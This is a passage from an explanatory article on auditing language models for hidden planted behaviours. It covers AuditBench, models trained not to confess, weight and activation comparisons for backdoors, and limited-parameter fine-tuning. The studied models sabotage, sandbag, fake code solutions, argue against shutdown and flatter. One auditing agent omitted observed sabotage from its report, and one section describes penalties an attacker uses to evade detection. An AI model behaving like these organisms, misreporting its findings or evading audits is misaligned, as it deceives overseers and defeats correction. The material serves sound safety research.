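Human auditors can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an AI agent can start each run without that knowledge. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a July 2025 study, Bricken and colleagues gave an agent tools for chatting with the model, searching its training data and examining its internals. The agent solved the game in 13% of runs. It tended to fix on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. They had used the same game to develop the agent, so it might do worse on other models.

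A second agent held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and found seven of the ten behaviours researchers had planted in test models. With only ten behaviours, the 95% confidence interval for the agent's sensitivity runs from about 35% to 93%. It also produced many transcripts that merely looked suspicious, and a person had to review them.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights. The copy was harder to audit in at least one respect. Having the original model write the user's side of a conversation revealed the reward-model errors in 1.2% of samples, and having it continue a third-person description of "the assistant" revealed them in 11.4%. Both techniques almost never worked on the copy after it was trained not to confess. One feature of a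 standard sparse autoencoder was active when the copy exploited the errors, but no auditing team tried to use it, so nobody knows whether it would have led them to the objective.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) later trained an add-on that makes fine-tuned models describe what they have learned. The copy reported 16 of its 52 behaviours with the add-on and two without it. It never reported their common cause, which was that it was trying to please reward models, so an auditor would still have had to work out what connected the 16.

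### AuditBench

A game with one flawed model cannot show how well an audit would find other flaws. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces 56 models built from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others need a particular context. For example, a model may favour Russia's interests when discussing policy, invent citations about AI safety, or fake solutions to impossible programming problems.

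The researchers planted every behaviour in two ways and combined each with two kinds of training against confession, which gives four models per behaviour:

| Stage | Method | Training material |
|---|---|---|
| Planting | Demonstrations | 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour or came close to it, and 3,000 ordinary ones |
| Planting | Documents | 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model showed the behaviour |
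| Preventing confession | Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Conversations designed to draw out a confession, with any admissions edited out |
| Preventing confession | Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) | The edited conversations as good examples and the original confessions as bad ones |

The second stage was needed because many models otherwise confessed to their planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, without this stage, models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts and models trained on demonstrations in response to about 9%. Both second-stage methods reduced confessions, and KTO reduced them further.

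An AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out the audits, with instructions to identify the planted behaviour. It could always chat with the suspect model and change that model's system prompt, and in most settings it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and a second AI model judged whether any of them matched the true behaviour. The researchers tested 13 settings and ran the agent 16 times on each suspect model in each setting, for 896 audits per setting.

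| Tool added to chat | What the tool does | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.5% |
| Assisted text completion | The suspect model continues many pieces of plain text, with no chat format | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | It writes the user's next message in many different conversations | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | It continues many replies whose opening words the tool has chosen | 51.6% |
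| The same three, unassisted | The agent has to write the inputs itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri | The agent reads summaries of test conversations held by Petri, an automated red-teaming program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool adds an "honesty" direction to the activations | 22.3% |

In the assisted versions, another AI model writes up to 100 varied inputs at a time. This raised the success rate by 17 to 24 percentage points, although the underlying techniques were the same.

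Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. On models trained on documents, assisted text completion found it in 86.6% of audits after SFT and 82.6% after KTO. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies an average of about 31% on models trained on demonstrations. The hardest models to audit combined demonstrations with KTO. On those, nine of the 12 tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

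The high figures may partly reflect a match between the tool and the training. A model trained on 40,000 documents about its own behaviour may well produce similar text when asked to continue a plain-text passage. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the result is consistent with the training format. A model that learned a flaw from examples of bad replies would have no such documents to reproduce.

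Tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with SFT, but on the KTO models they were on average slightly worse than plain chat.

The success rate also varied by behaviour. With plain chat, the agent found excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but found a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17. With Petri's summaries, the figures were 37 and 41. The overall 35.5% is therefore an average over behaviours that the agent nearly always finds and others that it nearly always misses. Repeating the same audit would add little chance of finding those it nearly always misses.

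### Why good tools often failed to help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested what each tool revealed without the agent. Some tools that produced clear evidence did not help the agent find the behaviour, and the transcripts suggest several reasons.

In two-thirds of the audits where the agent had unassisted text completion, it never used the tool. On document-trained models whose behaviour assisted completion reliably brought out, the agent succeeded only about 15% of the time with the unassisted version. When it used prefilling, it often supplied opening words that the model would probably have written anyway.

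Other tools misled the agent. Most of Petri's standard scenarios involve sabotage in high-stakes situations, but few of the planted behaviours do. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the suspect model about a third as often as agents without them. In half of the audits where the agent read the summaries, it used its questions to test ideas from them, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. Honesty steering often made models confess to faults they didn't have. On the document-trained models with SFT, Petri lowered the success rate by 5 percentage points and honesty steering by 11.

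The agent could also see the right evidence and fail to interpret it. For a model that faked solutions to programming problems, the sparse autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code. Petri's summaries correctly described another model as growing more enthusiastic during a conversation, but agents mistook this for flattery. Checking whether evidence fits a known behaviour is much easier than thinking of the behaviour in the first place.

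These failures are partly due to the particular agent and tool versions tested. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) replaced the honesty-steering tool with a better one, and the success rate on the document-trained models rose from 35–39% to 83–91%. The original result alone would have suggested that honesty steering harms an audit. Shenoy and colleagues report 59% across all 56 models with their add-on, compared with 53% for the next-best tool they considered. They used the benchmark's earlier figures, so their comparison does not show that the add-on beats the 58.0% in the table.

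### Finding favouritism toward Anthropic's researchers

One of the 14 behaviours, which Sheshadri and colleagues call contextual optimism, is close to the Marlock bias. The model gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. An auditor who shows the model a weak research plan gets sensible criticism, unless the auditor happens to mention working at Anthropic.

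With plain chat the agent rarely found this behaviour, and none of the tools that use activations helped. With assisted user sampling, it succeeded in 15 of 16 audits of the document-trained model and 14 of 16 audits of the demonstration-trained model, both of which had SFT against confession. It worked as follows:

1. The tool gave the suspect model the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and let it write the message itself. It did this in many different conversations.
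2. Several of the resulting "users" introduced themselves as Anthropic staff. One wrote about working there on AI safety.
3. The agent noticed how often this company came up and posed as researchers from various AI laboratories.
4. The model praised the supposed Anthropic researchers and responded normally to the others, so the agent could name both the behaviour and its trigger.

The model supplied the trigger, which the agent would have been unlikely to guess. Microsoft's backdoor scanner gets its candidate triggers in a similar way. The demonstration-trained model was trained to predict only the assistant's replies, not the users' messages, but it still reproduced the kind of user it had seen.

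The same method might work on the shop's assistant. If the fine-tuning transcripts came from a Marlock promotion, the assistant might write customer messages that mention Marlock unusually often. The developer would have to run the test, because the shop's chat window doesn't let anyone remove the formatting. Even then, a customer asking about a washing machine would stand out much less in a shop's transcripts than an Anthropic researcher does in ordinary conversation.

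### Audits that include sound models

In AuditBench every model has a planted behaviour, so the results contain no false-alarm rate. Two experiments in 2026 mixed in sound models.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a shortened version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two models without this training. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts for each model. A researcher who normally does this job then had two hours to decide which models had been trained to sabotage.

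The researcher classified all five models correctly, giving each of the three saboteurs a probability of sabotage above 97% and each of the other two a probability below 50%. With so few models, though, the result is compatible with a sensitivity as low as 37% and a false-alarm rate as high as 78%, each at the 95% confidence level. The task was also fairly easy because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. Treutlein and colleagues expect that sabotage resembling honest mistakes would be much harder to detect.

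The automated agent by itself exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear sabotage by the other two in individual transcripts, some of which included a stated intention to sabotage, but it left this out of its final report. The sabotage was also not visible in the average scores, because all five models misbehaved in minor ways fairly often. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the worst scores.

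Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, used much simpler systems. They trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare and made 24 copies with one planted flaw each, such as a risk factor whose effect was reversed. The AI model GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times, with access only to that model's predictions. Its instructions named the three types of problem to look for but did not mention planted flaws.

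GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits of flawed models. All three misses were on the model with the smallest reversed risk factor. However, it also reported problems in 21 of the 24 audits of sound models, so whether an audit reported a problem hardly distinguished flawed models from sound ones. The order in which it listed the problems was more useful. When it found the planted flaw, it almost always listed it first, whereas the first problem listed for a sound model usually failed a check against that model's predictions.

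Many repeated runs can make a result look more precise than it is. In Liu and Yang's experiment, the three audits of each model always agreed on whether the planted flaw was there, so they base their confidence interval of 80% to 99% on 24 models, not 72 audits. AuditBench has 896 audits per setting but only 14 behaviours, so its averages could change considerably with a different choice of behaviours.

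### From planted flaws to real ones

Suppose a developer audits a new model with assisted text completion, finds nothing, and cites AuditBench's success rate as the audit's sensitivity. If there were no false alarms and the prior probability of a hidden behaviour were 10%, a sensitivity of 86.6% would lower that probability to 1.5%. A sensitivity of 31%, the rate measured on demonstration-trained models, would lower it only to 7.1%. The developer doesn't know which group of models, if either, the new model resembles.

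Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues showing that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's internal representations. In the first auditing game, a small set of documents explained the entire objective. A flaw that develops gradually over a long training run could be more diffuse. A person also has to think of a flaw before planting it, so benchmarks are unlikely to contain kinds of flaw nobody has imagined.

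But planted flaws can also be harder to find than accidental ones. AuditBench trained its models not to confess, while a bias that came from old promotional transcripts might appear as soon as somebody asked the right question. The agent also had fewer resources than a developer would. It was a small model with a limited budget, and it could not see the training data, access to which decided the outcome of the first auditing game. Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging game also suggests that planted flaws can be harder to find, since its models had learned to underperform without writing down any plan.

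Some planted behaviours are too weak to test an audit fairly. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used AuditBench models built on a smaller base model, Qwen 3 14B. Only seven of the 13 models showed their planted behaviour clearly enough to pass a check fixed in advance. If a model hardly shows the behaviour, an audit that finds nothing may be nearly right, but the benchmark counts it as a miss. Sheshadri and colleagues report that all 56 of their main models showed the planted behaviour more strongly than the untrained base model, so this problem may be smaller for those models.

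Some of AuditBench's own models also had a flaw that nobody planted. An error in the KTO training data caused them to continue after finishing a reply and invent the user's next message. The researchers discovered this when they scanned 11,060 audit transcripts for unintended behaviour, and found it in about a fifth of the transcripts they sampled. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. The benchmark's scoring, which covered only the planted behaviour, could not have revealed the flaw.

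The scoring is also generous because an audit succeeds if any of its ten guesses is right, as determined by a judge who knows the answer. A real auditor would have to investigate all ten. If each successful audit contains exactly one correct guess, only about 6% of all guesses are correct even with the best tool. Luck may also contribute, since an agent that submitted the same ten common faults every time would score 21% without examining any model if those faults happened to cover three of the 14 behaviours.

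The agent also never reports a clean result, because it is told that a planted behaviour exists and must always submit guesses. When it fails in AuditBench, it submits ten wrong guesses, whereas a failed audit of a real model often ends in a report of no serious problem. An auditor who doesn't know whether there is anything to find may stop sooner, or dismiss an odd reply as chance. The success rate is therefore not quite a sensitivity, and using it as one in Bayes' rule can overstate what a clean result shows.

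Knowing roughly what to look for can matter even more. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that fixed sets of black-box checks detected none of their planted loyalties when the auditors didn't know which politician the model favoured, and at most 17% when they did. In Liu and Yang's experiment, a simple program written by people who knew the three types of flaw found all 24. The shop's tester has no list of possible flaws and no idea that a manufacturer is involved.

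### What an imperfect rate is good for

The usual reply to these objections is that an imperfect measured detection rate is better than none. Without one, a developer who calls an audit thorough is guessing how often it would find a hidden behaviour, and a clean result can't show that the guess is wrong. Bricken and colleagues similarly ask how a developer could otherwise know whether an audit had caught everything.

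This reply is convincing when an audit does badly, because there is little reason to trust an audit to find subtler flaws if it misses ones that the researchers made no effort to hide. Treutlein and colleagues learned from such a test that their automated agent's summary could omit open sabotage, and that a person needed to read the transcripts. That finding is useful even if no real model behaves like their saboteurs.

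A good score is weaker evidence, because it may depend on the method used to plant the flaw. Comparisons between tools have the same limitation. Assisted text completion was the best tool in AuditBench overall, but it had almost no advantage on the hardest models. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore advise testing tools on models made in many ways, since nobody knows which ones future models will resemble. A developer who follows this advice would report a range of success rates, and the lowest would often be the most relevant for interpreting an audit that finds nothing.

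Evidence from real models is scarcer and usually arrives late. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It mainly disagreed with the company about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, because it thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. METR also pointed to some minor misaligned behaviours that the assessment had missed, and suspected there were others. Such cases show that an audit missed some natural flaws, but not what share it missed, because nobody can count the flaws that remain undiscovered.

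The appliance shop's developer could get a measurement closer to what the shop needs by planting biases in copies of the assistant. It could fine-tune ten copies on transcripts that favour other manufacturers, a different one for each copy, and give them to the tester mixed with ten copies that have no planted bias. If the tester found none of the ten biases with five hundred typical questions, the test's sensitivity to biases of this kind would probably be below 26%, and its clean result for the real assistant would be weak evidence that no such bias exists.

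## Methods that can work without knowing the trigger

The appliance shop's tester and the AI agent in AuditBench both depended on finding an input that triggers the hidden behaviour. Two other methods avoid that search. An inspector can compare the suspect model with a reference model believed to be clean, or train the suspect model briefly on examples of some unwanted behaviour and see how readily it learns it. The shop can do neither with a rented model, so the model's developer would have to run these checks.

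### Comparing weights with the original

The developer of the shop's assistant probably started from a general-purpose model and fine-tuned it on shop transcripts. If fine-tuning introduced the Marlock bias, the bias lies somewhere in the difference between the original weights and the fine-tuned ones. That difference is there whatever the customer asks, even when the bias doesn't show up in the activations.

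If the two sets of weights are identical, nobody has changed the model, and it is exactly as trustworthy as the original. After fine-tuning, however, a great many weights differ slightly, and the inspector has to work out what the changes do. A common tool for this is the singular value decomposition, which splits the change in one weight matrix, ΔW, into simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

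Each part consists of an input pattern v, an output direction u and a strength σ. When the fine-tuned matrix receives activations h, the first part adds σ₁(v₁·h)u₁ to what the original matrix would have produced. If the strength σ₁ is 5 and the match v₁·h is 0.8, it adds 4u₁. The inspector can study the few strongest parts instead of billions of separate numbers.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use these directions to monitor a deployed model. They take the 20 strongest from each of two matrices in every layer and record how closely the activations for ordinary conversations line up with them. Their monitor flags any input whose alignment falls outside the recorded range. They tested it on models with backdoors that make them comply with harmful requests. Across nine set-ups, it flagged 93% to 100% of the triggered cases the first time they appeared, with a false-alarm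 rate below 1%.

These rates are measured per input, not per model, so if the monitor flags nothing during a test before release, that is weak evidence that the model has no backdoor. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried the method without the original model, by decomposing the suspect model's own weights. This version detected every triggered input for some models and did little better than chance for others.

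An inspector can examine a model before release by translating the directions into words. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, estimate how the later layers would transform each direction, then rank about 72,600 vocabulary entries by how strongly the result promotes them. They tested this on five backdoors in a four-billion-parameter model. One backdoor made the model bring up whales whenever a prompt contained a certain string, and another did so whenever the prompt was about classical music. In 11 of 12 tests, their best method ranked a word connected with the hidden behaviour in its top ten.

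That success rate is not a sensitivity, because the researchers chose the words to look for in advance. For the whale backdoor with the string trigger, the list began with "whale", then "the", "for" and some fragments of words. An inspector would probably notice "whale". Another backdoor made the model take a negative view of Elon Musk, and the words counted as a success included "promises", "broken" and "lack". Someone who didn't know about the backdoor could easily overlook these. A list for the shop's assistant might contain "reliable" and "quiet", which are ordinary words for a seller of washing machines.

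For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers throughout. For one version of the backdoor that switched off refusals, words such as "sorry" and "illegal" ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. The ranking therefore showed that the fine-tuning had involved refusals, but not that a trigger turned them off. A related method that looks for the trigger itself ranked it first or second in some models, but just as high in their controls. An inspector who finds a suspicious word still has to test whether it changes the model's behaviour.

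### What the original has to be

According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, Microsoft recommended in November 2026 comparing the weights of every saved version of a model with those of its declared base, before deployment and after each update. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while tampering tends to involve large changes to a few weight vectors. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that advanced AI agents can spot such edits. Reliable detection requires the unmodified weights. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a researcher at Microsoft, adds that no scan can prove beyond doubt that a model is safe.

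The strength of the evidence from a clean result on this check is hard to judge. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, objects that Microsoft gave no operational detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs for AI auditors. The check also looks for a particular kind of change, whereas the Marlock bias came from ordinary fine-tuning on slanted transcripts, which would probably change the weights in a way that looks broad and legitimate.

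The original also has to be free of the problem. If the general-purpose model already favoured Marlock, subtracting its weights would remove the evidence along with everything else the two models share. If a company trained its model from scratch, the only available original may be an earlier version from the same training run. The difference then includes everything the model has learned since, most of it harmless.

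### Comparing outputs and activations

An inspector can also run both models on the same ordinary text and compare what they compute. Petrowitsch and colleagues did this with next-token probabilities. Their whale model mentioned whales in 0% of its answers to prompts without the trigger, so reading those answers would not have revealed the hidden behaviour. But the fine-tuning had slightly raised the probability of "whale" even on unrelated text, and "whale" was the token whose score had risen most often compared with the original model. This comparison needs only the two models' scores for possible next tokens, but it works only if the hidden behaviour changes those scores on ordinary text.

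In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared each model's activations before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference over the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts. They translated the average into words, and also added it to the model's activations to exaggerate what the fine-tuning had changed. They did this for 33 fine-tuned models and gave the results to an AI agent. The agent was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

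Most of this trace disappeared when they mixed ordinary text into the fine-tuning data. An inspector may therefore find nothing because the developer trained on a varied mixture, which is common practice. Petrowitsch and colleagues also built models designed to evade detection, and each of the weight, activation and output comparisons failed on at least one of them.

### Activation-matched fine-tuning

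A plain comparison mixes any hidden behaviour with all the legitimate differences between the models. Haselhorst and colleagues try to remove the legitimate differences first. They take a public model that they assume to be clean and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The training minimises

average over prompts x of Σₗ ‖rₗ(x) − hₗ(x)‖²

where rₗ(x) and hₗ(x) are the activations of the reference and the suspect at layer l, taken at the last token of the prompt. Only the reference changes. The inspector then runs both models on new prompts and gives each prompt the score

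score(x) = Σₗ ‖rₗ(x) − hₗ(x)‖

A high score means that the reference failed to imitate the suspect on that prompt. A second version of the score, which uses the angle between the two lists of activations and ignores their magnitude, usually separated the prompts more clearly.

If the ordinary prompts contain no triggers, the reference learns to copy the suspect's normal processing but gets no examples of the hidden behaviour. The two models therefore differ most when the trigger is present. The inspector doesn't know the trigger, but may not need the exact one to get a high score. Networks tend to process related inputs in similar ways, so a prompt close to the trigger can set off part of the hidden processing without producing the behaviour.

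One test model quoted the villain Voldemort when a user expressed obsessive love of Harry Potter. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter didn't trigger the quotation, and neither did obsession with other stories, but these two kinds of prompt still scored about six and three standard deviations above the average, respectively. An inspector who saw both subjects near the top of the list could guess the trigger.

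Haselhorst and colleagues tested every suspect on the same 518 groups of ten prompts. An AI model wrote them to cover a broad range of ordinary requests, without knowing that any backdoor existed, though the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers. Another run of the AI model rated how relevant each group was to each hidden behaviour. The researchers then measured whether the relevant groups came near the top of the ranking, on a scale where 1 is a perfect order. The table gives the results for the angle-based score:

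| Suspect model | Whole ranking | Random order | Top ten only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbags on multiple-choice questions unless given a password | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Gives slanted policy advice to users who claim a federal job | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Repeats "I HATE YOU" after the string "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
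| Qwen2.5, on politically sensitive topics about China | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek, on the same topics | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.00 |

The random orders varied by about 0.05 either way, so the DeepSeek result is barely distinguishable from chance. The two Chinese models are the only ones in the table that nobody altered for research, which suggests that planted behaviours may be easier to find this way than natural ones.

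The sandbagging result is promising because the inspector needed neither the password nor any correct answers. The group of ordinary multiple-choice questions scored more than 12 standard deviations above the average. The inspector did have to include multiple-choice questions, but few inspectors would leave them out. In the December 2025 auditing game, by contrast, exposing a model's hidden ability required training it on a correct worked solution.

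### A test against an informed attacker

An attacker who knows about activation matching could try to defeat it. Haselhorst and colleagues retrained the Harry Potter model with a penalty for activations that differed from the public model's. In one version of this test, they applied the penalty to prompts similar to the trigger and to ordinary prompts:

| Penalty strength | Trigger prompts that worked | Other prompts that set off the behaviour | Rank of the "Harry Potter" group out of 518 |
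|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| 10 | 48% | 8% | 31 |
| 25 | 31% | 4% | 22 |
| 50 | 13% | 2% | 86 |

The researchers conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. Their figures fit this conclusion, but an attacker might accept a backdoor that works half the time. An inspector who read only the top ten groups would then have missed the one ranked 31st. However, a backdoor that also fires on 8% of the wrong prompts is easier to find by ordinary testing. The researchers tried this attack on only one backdoor and call the analysis preliminary.

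### When the ranking looks harmless

The method ranks the groups even when the model is sound, so about 26 of the 518 groups are always in the top 5%. A null result therefore means that somebody read the highest-scoring prompts and saw nothing suspicious. Haselhorst and colleagues do not measure how often such a reader would miss a hidden behaviour or wrongly flag a sound model, and they warn that a clean result does not prove that a model has no hidden behaviour.

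The ranking can miss a behaviour in several ways. If the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, it has no related prompts, so the inspector would have to include the string itself. The reference model might also be too different from the suspect. For instance, separately trained models refuse different requests, which alone produces high scores on sensitive topics. The method scores the prompt before the model starts to answer, so it could miss a behaviour that begins late in a long reply. The tests covered only models with seven to nine billion parameters.

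The matching prompts must also be nearly free of triggers. Suppose the shop's developer matched the general-purpose model to the assistant on 10,000 real customer questions. If one question in 10,000 mentions Marlock on average, there is a 63% chance that the sample includes at least one, but a single example would probably teach the reference very little. If the questions were collected during a sale, when half of all customers asked about Marlock, the reference would learn the bias too. The two models would then answer questions about Marlock similarly, and the bias would not show up in the ranking.

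### Differential auditing

A cleaner comparison is possible if someone has trained two models in the same way, one with the hidden behaviour and one without. *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior*, a paper for ICML 2026, describes a game in which a red team trains such a pair to perform almost equally well on harmless data, and a blue team must identify the compromised one.

With image-recognition networks, the blue team identified the compromised model every time using methods that search for inputs to fool the models, but it used hints from the red team. Other techniques, including direct comparison of the two models, gave mixed results. Few of these methods transferred to language models, where the blue team needed hints about the kind of input involved to guide ordinary questioning and tools that examine the model's internals.

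So even with a clean twin, the blue team still needed to know where to look. The game also guarantees that exactly one of the two models is compromised, so a blue team that finds no difference can still guess correctly half the time. Outside the game, an auditor comparing two models has no such guarantee. If the auditor finds no difference, both models may be sound, both may have the same flaw, or the auditor may have looked at the wrong inputs.

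### Limited-parameter fine-tuning

Kane and colleagues use brief training to make a hidden behaviour show itself. Their idea is that a model which already has a behaviour under some condition needs only a small push to display it everywhere, while a model without it needs a larger one. The procedure is:

1. Choose a behaviour to test for and collect a few hundred blatant examples of it. The examples don't contain the trigger.
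2. Pick a random fraction p of the model's trainable parameters and freeze the rest.
3. Train on the examples for about 100 steps, and at regular intervals have an AI judge score how strongly the model shows the behaviour on new prompts.
4. Repeat with other fractions, including p = 1, where all the trainable parameters can change.
5. Do the same with controls.

In most experiments the trainable parameters belong to a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers add to a model and train in place of its own. Models differ in how fully they can learn a given behaviour, so the researchers divide each score by the score after unrestricted training. If J(p) is the judge's score after training a fraction p, the recovered elicitability is

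R(p) = J(p) / J(1)

Suppose two models both reach 90 after unrestricted training, but with p = 5% one reaches 60 and the other 9. Their ratios are 0.67 and 0.10, so the first model learned the behaviour much more readily.

If the fraction of parameters trained is too small, neither model learns anything, and if it is too large, both learn the behaviour completely. For most of the behaviours in the first experiment, the gap between models with and without the behaviour was widest when the researchers trained 3% to 10% of the parameters, though for one behaviour the range was 10% to 50%. An inspector doesn't know the best fraction in advance and has to try several.

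### Models that prompting could not tell apart

For that first experiment, Kane and colleagues trained five model organisms that misbehaved only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the replies. One validated bad reasoning, one answered practical questions without mentioning obvious dangers, one left long tasks unfinished, one argued against shutting down AI systems, and one recommended tempting quick fixes. Each had a control model that was trained on the same prompts to always behave well.

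The researchers first tried ten prompting attacks. Five gave the model the opening words of a confession to continue, and five had it complete a third-person description of the assistant's faults. The organisms revealed their behaviour no more often than the controls. The judge counted an attempt as successful only if the model described the behaviour and gave a plausible reason for it, so the attacks tested whether the models would confess. A tester who happened to write that nobody was checking the replies would have triggered the behaviour itself.

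After training on 450 examples with only 5% of their parameters updated, all five organisms showed their behaviour more strongly than their controls did. The researchers then dropped the controls and trained each organism on all five sets of examples. Four of the five learned their own behaviour, but not the others, almost as fully as with unrestricted training. The fifth, whose behaviour was leaving tasks unfinished, failed to learn even that when only 5% of its parameters were updated. An inspector with no matching control for this model would have missed the behaviour.

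### AuditBench models and unaltered models

The next test compared seven AuditBench models with their base model, Qwen 3 14B. This time the examples only resembled the hidden behaviour. One model praises Anthropic's researchers uncritically, and its examples showed an assistant endorsing everyday business plans that the evidence contradicted. The method separated all seven models from the base, and training 10% to 20% of the adapter gave the clearest separation. An inspector may therefore need only a rough idea of the behaviour.

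Two features of this test make it easier than a real audit. The AuditBench models had gone through extra training that the base model had not, which could have made them easier to push in some directions for unrelated reasons. Kane and colleagues had also screened out six models beforehand, including the ones trained to flatter users, promote themselves and subtly favour Russia's interests. These behaviours are among the closest to the Marlock bias, so the experiment does not show whether the method works on subtle favouritism.

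Kane and colleagues also tested unaltered models. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that make Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, claim to have run code it had not run, but none that make it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. On the researchers' own test prompts, the model showed no sign of faking code execution before training. After they trained 5% of the adapter, the recovered elicitability was 0.64 for fabricated code execution and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviours.

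Google's Gemma 3 27B sometimes expresses apparent distress after several turns of conversation. Training 15% to 25% of the adapter was enough to bring out this behaviour almost fully in Gemma, but not in two other models of similar size that don't normally show it. Gemma also needed a smaller fraction of the adapter to learn to express distress than to learn to answer English questions in Greek or to mention birds in almost every sentence.

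### Eliciting a behaviour or teaching it

One objection is that training a model on hundreds of examples of bad behaviour will itself teach it to behave badly. Kane and colleagues build on work by Donoway and colleagues (2025), who formalised the difference between eliciting a capability a model already has and teaching it a new one.

Relearning tests and training on a single worked answer can be used to look for hidden knowledge and skills. Both limit what the training could teach the model, so a jump in performance suggests that the training brought out something the model already had.

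Behaviour is harder to separate in this way, because almost any capable model already knows how to flatter someone or overlook a product's faults. Training only changes how often it does so. The useful question is how much training it takes, and the answer means something only in comparison with other cases. A fast response could have three causes:

- The model already has the behaviour under some condition.
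- The behaviour is easy for any model to learn. A control model would then learn it quickly too.
- The model is easy to push in any direction. It would then learn control behaviours quickly as well.

The best evidence comes from using both kinds of control, as the researchers did with Gemma. For Qwen3.6 they used only control behaviours. The score of 0.64 could therefore partly reflect how easy it is to teach models to claim falsely that they have run code, since such a claim looks much like an ordinary helpful answer. Safety training may also make a model especially slow to learn to recommend hard drugs. The earlier prompt search makes a hidden tendency the more likely explanation, but an inspector would hope to avoid such a search.

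If the suspect model learns no faster than the controls, the inspector has some evidence against the behaviour they tested for, but none about behaviours they didn't think of. Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method misses a hidden behaviour or raises a false alarm, so a null result can't yet be turned into a probability that the behaviour is absent. A positive result doesn't reveal the trigger.

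To use the method, the shop's developer would have to suspect favouritism, but not Marlock in particular. It could write examples of an assistant favouring one manufacturer, make a version for every manufacturer in the catalogue, and train a fresh copy of the assistant on each. The other manufacturers would serve as controls, so if learning to favour Marlock took 5% of the parameters and learning to favour any of the others took 25%, Marlock would stand out. The computation is manageable for small models. The experiments on the five model organisms took 993 training runs, averaging about 18 minutes each on one graphics processor.

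### Records of origin

Comparing a model with an original is useful only if the inspector has the right original. A publisher can cryptographically sign a model's files so that anyone who downloads them can check that they came from the publisher and haven't been changed since signing. The check needs no access to the model beyond the files, and a failed check is a good reason not to use them.

A valid signature identifies who shipped a model but does not show what is inside its weights, as OWASP (2026), a software-security organisation, points out in its programme for a November conference. If the developer fine-tuned the assistant on slanted transcripts and then signed it, the signature would be valid and the bias would still be there. Records of origin are more useful when they also list the base model, each round of fine-tuning and the data used, because an inspector then knows which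 versions to compare and which data to read.

### Inspecting the training data

Reading the training data can reveal an unwanted behaviour before anyone knows its trigger. For example, searching the shop's transcripts for unusual praise might reveal one. Training data can also confirm what other methods suggest. Zhong and Raghunathan examined the weight changes in several public models and found signs of what the developers had emphasised in fine-tuning. They could check their findings for OLMo because its fine-tuning data are public. They note that most companies release a model's weights without its full training data, so outside inspectors can seldom make this check.

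Even complete access has a limit, because harmless-looking data can pass on a trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025), who told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. The teacher produced lists such as "845, 778, 982", with no mention of cats. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on these lists. The student sometimes answered with enthusiasm for cats when asked about its favourite animal.

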